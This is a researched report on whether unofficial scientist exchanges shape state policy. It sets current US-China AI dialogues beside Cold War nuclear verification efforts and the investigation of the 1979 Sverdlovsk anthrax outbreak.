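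The series refused corporate money but still had ties to AI developers and governments. Three past or present leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed statements. In 2023, Guest and colleagues described the academy as a state-funded, quasi-government organisation and a leading developer of frontier models. An American official who distrusts companies might distrust the academy just as much.

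The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua deals more directly with military questions. R. David Edelman, a former American official with seven years' experience of the dialogue, told Brookings that it rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. He thinks the advantage of such talks over official ones is time rather than better access, since serving officials cannot spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write fifty-page studies of every problem.

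Participants in the dialogue explained their methods in a public discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In the early rounds, each side wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said the memos addressed the danger that each country would cut corners because it thought the other did not understand these failures and would rush ahead without safeguards. The memos showed each team that its counterparts did understand these failures.

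Later, participants played out imagined crises, sometimes in mixed teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, did not say which country had caused the accident, so that both sides could treat it as a shared problem. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, so each learned which dangers the other feared most.

None of this required a company to disclose anything. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity, funded the dialogue. The dialogue had one link to the industry through Meserole, who by January 2025 was running the Frontier Model Forum, a body that frontier AI companies set up to work on safety.

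Former officials and soldiers have led other talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting in May 2024 that included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. In an earlier exercise, participants imagined an AI weapon killing another country's pilot because of an error in its algorithm. They concluded, much as the 2024 data-exchange proposal did, that nobody would believe it was an accident without earlier work on safety and openness. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

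According to an article in China-US Focus, most people at Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and the talks need more scientists and people from industry, who know how the technology works in practice. So people can support unofficial diplomacy and still think it has involved companies too little.

### The companies' reply

Scientists can test only the models that companies and governments let them use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it. The US government then restricted foreign access, and by July the more capable Mythos 5 was available only to approved American users. Even a neutral joint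 panel of American and Chinese scientists could hardly have tested these models.

Officials have better access, but it is incomplete. According to GCSP, an American executive order from June 2026 directs agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and because it is tied to release, it could miss models that a company keeps for internal use.

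Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls frontier developers the world's foremost experts on the products they are building. Singer, who convenes unofficial US-China talks, wants the American government to work closely with developers on the official ones, partly because officials might otherwise give away commercial or national-security secrets without realising it. Edelman notes that "intergovernmental" at the UN usually means companies and civil society are not invited, which is awkward when private companies largely invented the technology.

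Companies could supply all this evidence and expertise without running the talks. A government could require access by law, and a scientific host could invite a company's engineers to answer questions for an afternoon.

### Where the three views part

People disagree about whether unofficial exchanges change what states do, and most of the testimony comes from participants. Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, was proud that the presidents had endorsed human control of nuclear weapons after his group had agreed on it. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both governments already favoured the principle, the dialogue may have changed little. An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the results of the presidents' 2023 summit without Track II work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces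 China's AI safety institute partly to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists and to the presence of leading Chinese figures at international forums. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has been in the Brookings dialogue from the start, conceded that political tension had made its progress difficult and somewhat limited.

A second dispute is about deception. One American in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the participants. He did not mind, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, defended official talks partly because they help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A channel that both sides use for intelligence can also carry false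 information. A government that lies in official talks at least risks its credibility in the next round, while a scientist or company engineer might repeat a falsehood in good faith and be more persuasive because they believe it.

Even an honest company may not be believed. It can choose which model to test and which results to publish, so advocates of neutral science would want someone else to repeat the work. Singer writes that the Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. If laboratories in rival countries can reach similar results with their own tests, each government has less need to trust the other's companies. But this was one executive's comparison, and neither government can learn from it about models the other side has kept to itself.

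The remaining dispute is whether anyone can contain the companies' interests. Singer thinks governments can use companies' expertise while watching for their motives. The Safe AI Forum refuses companies' money but lets their staff sign its statements, and the GCSP article proposes requiring companies to report their own failures. A stricter approach would exclude companies from the talks, but governments have commercial interests too. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese government's objection to American trade restrictions drew the discussion away from safety.

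## Did nuclear scientists' exchanges change what states did?

Unofficial talks have a much longer record on nuclear weapons than on AI. American and Soviet physicists met for decades during the Cold War, and their governments later signed treaties on some of the subjects the physicists had discussed. That sequence alone is weak evidence that the meetings changed what the governments did. To show that they did, a historian has to trace an idea or a measurement from a meeting to someone with power, and give reasons to think that person would otherwise have decided differently.

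Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has made the fullest attempt to answer this question for the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews. He concluded in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that international networks of scientists and peace campaigners were at times crucial in moving Soviet policy towards moderation, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the ideas to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and want the same policy. In his account, these experts worked out the theory of nuclear arms control, the American government took it up, and it then spread to Moscow.

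### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defences

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first meeting. Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* describes how Eaton and the scientists' leaders then competed for influence over the conferences. The scientists eventually cut their ties to him and were short of money for years afterwards, according to EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

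Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend. The Americans had more freedom. Some still kept in close touch with the White House, partly so that foreign colleagues would take them seriously (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

The strongest claim for Pugwash's influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that these defences would make both countries less safe. The cheapest way to counter them is to build enough warheads to overwhelm them, so they would speed up the arms race. They would also work better against retaliation weakened by a first strike than against a full attack, which would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Many Soviet participants found this reasoning unfamiliar, since their armed forces still planned to strike first if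 war looked imminent.

There is good evidence that the Americans changed some minds. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), examined each step of Evangelista's case. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who had met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings.

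The smaller meetings seem to have had much of the influence on policy. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives a large share of the credit to a US-Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the group's American side from 1962 to 1975. Kubbig thinks the large conferences were a useful forum but too unwieldy to influence policy alone.

It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had the connections to reach Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and his prime minister. Soviet leaders also noticed when a scientist and a military official from their delegation disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. But Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed to leaders directly, which may only reflect Soviet secrecy.

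Some of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Evangelista particularly valued a 1972 archival report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group and was trying to justify continued government support. That same year, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, Millionshchikov said that Pugwash had examined proposals that later went into a series of treaties.

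The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only two missile-defence sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. Soviet leaders had reasons to sign besides the scientists' argument. They wanted an arms control success with Washington, and they may already have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it. Rani still calls the treaty a big win for unofficial diplomacy, and a commenter on the study reasonably asked how the two judgements are consistent.

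Adler's account is stronger evidence for the influence of experts than for the influence of their exchanges. If the American government adopted the experts' ideas as its negotiating position, Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American negotiators instead of from scientists.

Pugwash also explains little about why the Americans signed the ABM Treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* documents that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted a limited missile defence in 1969. Cameron's *Double Game* argues that a sudden shift in public and congressional opinion that year forced Nixon to give it up.

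Other historians are cautious about the influence of Pugwash as a whole. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, say its influence is difficult to assess because many relevant papers are still classified. They add that people in or close to the movement wrote several of the existing accounts. They think Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion and may have affected policy directly, but they also cite critics who saw the Western scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call its impact on world politics modest.

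Pugwash probably helped Soviet leaders understand an American idea sooner and take it more seriously, but nobody has shown that Pugwash was decisive in bringing about the treaty. The treaty also had a limited effect, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The next case involved instruments as well as arguments. The 1963 test ban covered all nuclear tests except those underground. American opponents of a wider ban said that the Soviets could muffle explosions in deep caverns, and the Soviets distrusted American demands for frequent inspections. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing unilaterally, but President Reagan did not join him.

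*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by participants. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed at a workshop in Moscow that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run monitoring stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, a vice-president of the academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev, obtained the Soviet government's approval within days. The two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May.

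Private donors paid for the American side. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put its first-year costs at $2.4 million. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, and the Soviet side built the permanent buildings. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986, and stations at Bayanaul and Karasu opened by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

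To check a test ban with seismometers, which record the shaking of the ground, an analyst first has to pick out an underground explosion from other vibrations. Background noise hides small events, so the teams drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where the ground is quieter. Being close to the explosion also helps, because rapid vibrations fade faster with distance than slow ones. The council expected its borehole instruments to detect explosions at the test site equivalent to a few tons of TNT, thousands of times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb.

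The analyst then has to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Rapid vibrations help here too, as von Hippel and colleagues show with a recording made in Norway on 14 September 1979. Vibrations between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second showed a distant earthquake, while those between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles showed a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet nuclear test.

Telling earthquakes from nuclear tests can clear a state of suspicion as well as expose a secret test. On 1 August 1986, during Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, the ground shook near the Soviet test sites at Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that records from the region left the cause uncertain, but records from distant stations showed that it was an earthquake.

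Under a treaty that limits the size of tests, the analyst also has to estimate the explosion's yield, or energy. A common formula is *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend on the site. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the rock under one site lets waves through so easily that it adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons will look like one of 250, which is over the 150-kiloton limit the two countries agreed to in 1974.

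The real numbers were different, but American officials had made this kind of mistake. The Earth's upper mantle absorbs less energy from seismic waves beneath Kazakhstan than beneath Nevada, and according to Cochran, the American government had not properly corrected for this when it accused the Soviets of breaking the limit.

The new stations let seismologists measure the correction. A seismic wave weakens as much going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. Seismologists could therefore record a Nevada test in Kazakhstan, compare the reading with those from well-calibrated stations elsewhere, and work out how much to adjust their estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran's preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

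Three stations around one site could not monitor a whole country. Cochran cited an estimate that verifying a one-kiloton limit would take about 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, if a violator tried to muffle the blast.

The Soviets also restricted what the stations could record. When they resumed testing in February 1987, they insisted on switching the instruments off around each test. A military officer flew in to seal them and returned the day after the explosion. Delays in getting the teams back kept the stations off for about half of the following weeks. Cochran argued that this mattered little, since the project was meant to show that scientists could rule out secret tests. The shutdowns also had a benefit, because the council began to receive formal advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

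The American government was less welcoming in some ways than the Soviet one. It would not let the visiting Soviet seismologists see the proposed Nevada sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The seismologists refused, so the two teams met in California and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

The most immediate political effect was in Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The council reported that several moderate members saw the stations as a possible sign that the Soviets had changed their minds about verification. But Congress dropped the measure that autumn, and no law halted American testing until October 1992. That law also required negotiations on a full ban, which produced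 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it is hard to say how much the three seismic stations contributed.

The effect on the Soviet side was also limited. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the agreement, so the scientists did not have to persuade him to want a ban. They gave him a quick way to show that he would accept foreign instruments near his most secret sites. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, counts nuclear testing among the issues on which such networks had considerable success in the 1980s. He adds that after 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, they became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them adopted. This fits the testing case, where a single adviser with access to Gorbachev could get an unusual project approved over a weekend only while one man had the power to decide.

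### The official experiment of 1988

The two governments soon ran a measurement experiment of their own. They had still not ratified the 1974 treaty with the 150-kiloton limit because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, which estimates yield from how fast the shock wave travels through rock within a few tens of metres of the explosion. Soviet experts objected that its accuracy depended on information about the rock and the placement of the equipment, so it would work badly if the host country was cheating. It was also unreliable below about 75 kilotons, which made it more useful for limiting large tests than for banning all of them.

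In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They proposed to settle the argument by testing the methods together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion on its own territory while teams from both measured it, first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and then at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. On the day of the second explosion, Washington announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides then agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

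This is the clearest case, because the governments named a technical obstacle, asked their experts to remove it, and then ratified the treaty. But government employees did the work with government funding, so it is stronger evidence for the value of official technical talks than of private channels.

The private project may have made the official one easier for the Soviets to accept, since they had already allowed American instruments near Semipalatinsk. But the idea predated the private project. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in Nevada in April 1986, the month before Cochran's agreement.

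Involving technical experts did not keep politics out of the argument either. Van der Vink and Paine, who reviewed the negotiations of 1982 to 1990, accept that the talks improved verification and changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. They also accuse opponents of a test ban of exaggerating the uncertainties of seismic monitoring so that the United States could keep testing. Paine had a stake in the dispute because he had worked as a congressional aide on the 1986 vote to restrict testing.

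### American and Russian weapons laboratories after 1992

The weapons scientists kept in touch after the experiment. In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Soviet weapons physicist, invited American colleagues to the closed cities that housed the Soviet laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, struggled to get permission for further exchanges until early December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* says the laboratory directors were visiting each other by February 1992. Hecker flew into Sarov, a city the Soviet government had removed from its maps.

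The participants worked for their governments' laboratories and began with unclassified physics. In a review of the collaborations, Lindemuth says this prepared the way for joint work on controlling nuclear materials. By then, Washington worried less about a Russian attack than about the theft or sale of weapons, materials and expertise from Russia's bankrupt nuclear complex. Russian experts feared much the same thing, so the scientists did not have to persuade either side that the problem was real.

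In his *Epilogue* to a history of the programme, Hecker points out that nobody stole or sold a weapon, Russia lost very little nuclear material, and there was no serious accident. He gives the scientists much of the credit, but he was one of the main participants, and it is difficult to explain why something did not happen. Money from other agreements also helped.

The largest of those agreements offers unusually direct evidence for the value of unofficial meetings, because historians can identify who proposed it, at which meeting and to which official. Von Hippel and colleagues describe a workshop in Washington in October 1991 at which Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister. Neff suggested that Moscow dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The two governments adopted the idea. It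 also helped that Russia badly needed the money. Over 20 years, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, and the sales brought in about $17 billion.

The laboratory exchanges lasted about two decades, but the scientists' good relations could not protect the programme once their governments fell out. Friction had built up on the American side, where Lindemuth points to rejected Russian proposals and unkept promises. Relations deteriorated much further after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* describes the areas of joint work shrinking as relations plunged, even though the participants had built real trust since 1992.

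### American and Chinese laboratories in the 1990s

The American exchanges with China were shorter and ended more abruptly. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the programme to July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Department of Energy to set it up. Prindle managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved. Participants on both sides worked for state institutions, and the American laboratories' main partner was the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons.

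The Americans offered their knowledge of how to track nuclear material and monitor arms control agreements. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia had already arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

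In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the submarine-launched W88. The committee also claimed that Chinese scientists had used the exchanges to obtain secrets. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) says the United States cancelled the programme in the aftermath.

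China denied stealing anything, and the Arms Control Association noted that outside experts and even some committee members questioned the committee's conclusions. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) published a critique from Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report*. One contributor, Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that strict controls had governed the exchanges from the start. His own laboratory was among those under suspicion, so he was hardly neutral.

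Di Capua called the suspension a setback and said the benefits were only beginning. That is plausible, but it also means the programme had achieved little by the time it ended. It led to no agreement comparable to the 1974 treaty's verification rules. The clearest gain for the United States was better intelligence about Chinese tests, which is not the same as trust and may have made Chinese officials warier.

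The accusation also led the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee to call for a "tourniquet" on visits by foreign scientists to American laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation* warned that this could cut off the work with Russia too. Fifteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the United States and China to resume exchanges, starting with less sensitive subjects.

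### When exchanges made a difference

Receptive leadership seems to have mattered most. Gorbachev's support let Velikhov approve in days what earlier Soviet leaders would probably have refused. Rani similarly concludes that if the scientists made the decisive difference to the missile-defence treaty, it was because Soviet leaders already had other reasons to agree. Scientists with good access can speed up a decision that leaders are inclined to make, but there is much less evidence that they can persuade a hostile government. The Reagan administration remained opposed to a test ban however well the stations worked.

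Narrow questions, such as what a radar was for, were easier to settle. In 1987 Velikhov took American visitors, including three members of Congress, to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which some Americans suspected was meant to direct missile defences. In an afternoon, the visitors saw that it had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that the spacing of its receivers suited early warning instead. But the radar's location still broke the 1972 treaty. The Soviet foreign minister admitted this in 1989, and the government began to dismantle the radar.

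Evidence that both sides could check helped, but did not guarantee an agreement. In July 1989 Soviet and American scientists measured radiation from a nuclear-armed missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, each using their own instruments. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead's neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. American negotiators had rejected limits on such missiles, arguing that nobody could tell nuclear ones from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. Another method from the same collaboration uses traces in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American government laboratory confirmed that the method works, but no arms control agreement has used it.

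Visitors who check one site also learn little about other sites. While Soviet officials were showing visitors around radars and warships, their government was hiding an enormous biological weapons programme.

Finally, it helped that the participants had little to gain commercially, although none was entirely disinterested. The environmental group wanted a test ban, and the weapons laboratories had programmes to defend. Pugwash's leaders worried enough about appearances to distance themselves from Eaton, who was only their donor. Cochran's group could publish an embarrassing seismic record without losing a customer. Unlike any of these groups, an AI company presenting its own test results would be describing a product that its income depends on.

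## Scientist exchanges in biological arms control

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from far outside the test site, but outsiders have much less to measure when a state runs a biological weapons programme. As the American biologist Joshua Lederberg explained to Soviet colleagues in 1986, a plant that makes forbidden quantities of a germ can be fairly small, and it needs almost the same tools, training and knowledge as medical research.

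The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work on germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It does not provide for routine inspections, and *3D BIO* (Lentzos, 2015) calls this unusual for an arms control treaty. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) found that there was still no clear agreement on what verifying the convention would mean. A government that suspected another of cheating had to rely largely on intelligence and on what the other side's scientists said.

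### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it through the skin, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in the spores. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19.

In January 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt reported that an explosion at a military site had released a cloud of bacteria and killed roughly a thousand people. When the American embassy asked for an explanation that March, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold in violation of veterinary rules. The US government rejected this explanation. Two Soviet physicians published an article supporting the official account, but it omitted the number of cases and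 mentioned no deaths.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government's 1980 inquiry, wanted to question the Soviet doctors himself. Meselson (1986) records in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* that the head of the Pugwash secretariat passed his request to a Soviet ambassador in July 1986. By the end of August, Meselson was in Moscow meeting four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak.

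In April 1988 two of those physicians and a colleague presented their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. More than 200 scientists and arms control specialists took part, including some from the American government. The senior visitor, Pyotr Burgasov, had directed the 1979 response as deputy minister of health.

According to the visitors, a plant near Sverdlovsk had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly, and workers had moved the raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. Livestock ate the meal and caught anthrax, and their owners sold the meat privately. The physicians counted 96 human cases. Seventeen people had the skin form and survived, while 79 had the intestinal form and 64 of them died. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at a ceramics factory where infected beef had gone on sale. One physician showed autopsy photographs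 of intestinal bleeding. The visitors also said no military personnel had fallen ill.

Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, judged this account "plausible and consistent" with what was known from earlier outbreaks. He thought further Soviet documents might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural, and he wanted the next American administration to review the US account. President Reagan had told Congress a few months earlier that the Soviet explanation still did not fit the information his government had. Meselson still considered the matter open, and he and the other participants planned to interview survivors, review the autopsy material and compile detailed data on the cases.

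### The victims and the wind

They got the chance only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details, and the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament later expressed doubt. Meselson's team of American and Russian researchers began work in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

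Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers pieced the cases together from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government was using to compensate their families. The researchers compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. Meselson had wondered whether families would throw the interviewers out, but "everybody gave them tea and cake," he recalled in The Scientist's *Matthew Meselson*.

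*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. The full toll is still uncertain, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of them survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Sixty of the 66 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

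The map also helped to date the release. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded illness began on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction. It is very unlikely that bad meat sold at scattered private markets would have caused a pattern of cases that matched the wind direction on a single day.

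One objection was that a leak from the compound should have caused many more cases close by than farther away. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. As the cloud drifts, it thins, but it also widens and passes over more people. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the centre line falls by a factor of 40, but the total dose across the cloud's width falls only by a factor of four.

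*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised separate evidence from pathologists who had carried out autopsies in 1979 and found that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The map proved that the anthrax had come from a military site and that the Soviet explanation was false. But the fieldwork did not show what Compound 19 had been doing with anthrax, so proof of a weapons programme had to come from elsewhere. Meselson and Guillemin's team estimated that the release was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. American intelligence agencies had believed it was some ten kilograms, according to Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*. Wade noted that a gram might have come from a large research experiment, and that the Convention permits research, but he also asked why a government would lie so elaborately about a mere research accident.

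### Why goodwill and expertise were not enough

Several of the Americans who heard the Soviet physicians in 1988 also worked on the 1994 study, so incompetence does not explain the earlier mistake. Medical knowledge alone could not settle whether the anthrax was airborne or food-borne. Meselson had pointed out in 1988 that doctors can hardly tell the two apart by the symptoms, and that there was little scientific literature on the intestinal form.

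The false account also fitted the known facts well, and it explained better than the true account why hardly any children had fallen ill. The Soviet physicians said that families saved scarce meat for the adults who did the heaviest work, and that schools served only inspected meat. The 1994 study had no explanation for the absence of younger patients. The ceramics factory stood in the path of the wind, but the cases there also looked like evidence of bad beef.

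A list of who had fallen ill and where they had been that week would have distinguished the two accounts, but the Soviet government controlled that information. The team later got wind records from an archive in Colorado, but these would not have helped on their own, because without the victims' addresses nobody could have known which day's wind to look for.

American scientists also had some reason to distrust their own government. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. The first accusation was correct, but Meselson had helped to discredit the second by showing that samples of the supposed toxin, known as yellow rain, were bee droppings. Finding that error may have made him more inclined to suspect the government of others.

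It is unclear how much each Soviet physician knew. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in 1979 and interpreted for Meselson in Moscow in 1986, later co-authored the study that refuted the official account. Some of the Soviet scientists who met an American delegation in October 1986 said privately that they had learned about the outbreak only while preparing for the meeting. Meselson did not intend to deceive anyone, but his endorsement made the Soviet story more credible in the West than the Soviets could have made it themselves.

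Scientists can sincerely pass on a false account that their government has given them, so their listeners cannot detect the falsehood by judging the scientists' honesty.

In 1992 the team no longer had to rely on one official source. Families remembered where the victims had been, and the researchers could check one record against another. Sixty-one gravestones, for instance, carried names from the compensation list. But the team got this access only because the state had changed. A local university invited them, a Russian legislator gave them the list, and an adviser to Yeltsin wrote letters of introduction.

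### The academies' exchanges

The 1986 meeting was the first of four that the American and Soviet academies of sciences held on biological weapons by October 1989. The weapons inspector David Kelly (2002) explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* that the secret Soviet weapons programme continued throughout, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 as a civilian cover.

The first meeting, in Moscow, was friendly. According to the private minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1986), the participants quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. John Steinbruner, an American political scientist, described the problem as "almost entirely in the future". A Soviet delegate said he did not think anyone was violating the Convention. The host institute's director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was abroad. ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*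 recounts a Wall Street Journal claim that military laboratories for genetic research had been set up under his direction.

Later meetings were more technical. In London in April 1989, Steinbruner proposed limits on how much of a germ a country could keep, measured in doses that would each infect half the people exposed to them (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). For serious agents such as anthrax, a country would have to disclose any stock above 10¹² doses and could not normally hold more than 10¹⁵. When the groups met again that October, a Soviet military scientist, Colonel Rayevskiy, sensibly objected that the upper limit would allow 500 tons of anthrax. He may have known nothing about what other parts of his government were doing.

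The academies also arranged laboratory visits. In May 1988 the Soviet delegation toured part of the US Army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. The National Academy of Sciences (1988) noted that the tour was brief and that the Soviets asked why security was so heavy. This led Alexis Shelokov, an American vaccine researcher, to work out what a useful inspection would require. He wanted inspectors to receive floor plans, records of laboratory infections and details of equipment such as fermentation tanks and aerosol chambers before the visit. He also thought they should be free to interview staff at every level while on site.

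On 7 October 1989 the Americans became the first foreigners to visit the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. The decision to approve the visit had gone up to the chief of the Soviet General Staff. The institute's director told them that it did no classified work and produced nothing in large quantities, according to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1989). In four hours there, the visitors saw rather primitive laboratories. The director's account may well have been true of his own institute, but Leningrad also had Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, which worked on plague. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior figure there, defected to Britain late that year and gave Western governments a credible inside account, which three years of academy meetings had not produced.

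There is no sign that the exchanges slowed the Soviet programme, and their ground rules may have made it easier to mislead. The two sides could not publicise the content of the meetings or issue joint conclusions, which encouraged frank discussion but kept outside experts from challenging what the delegates said.

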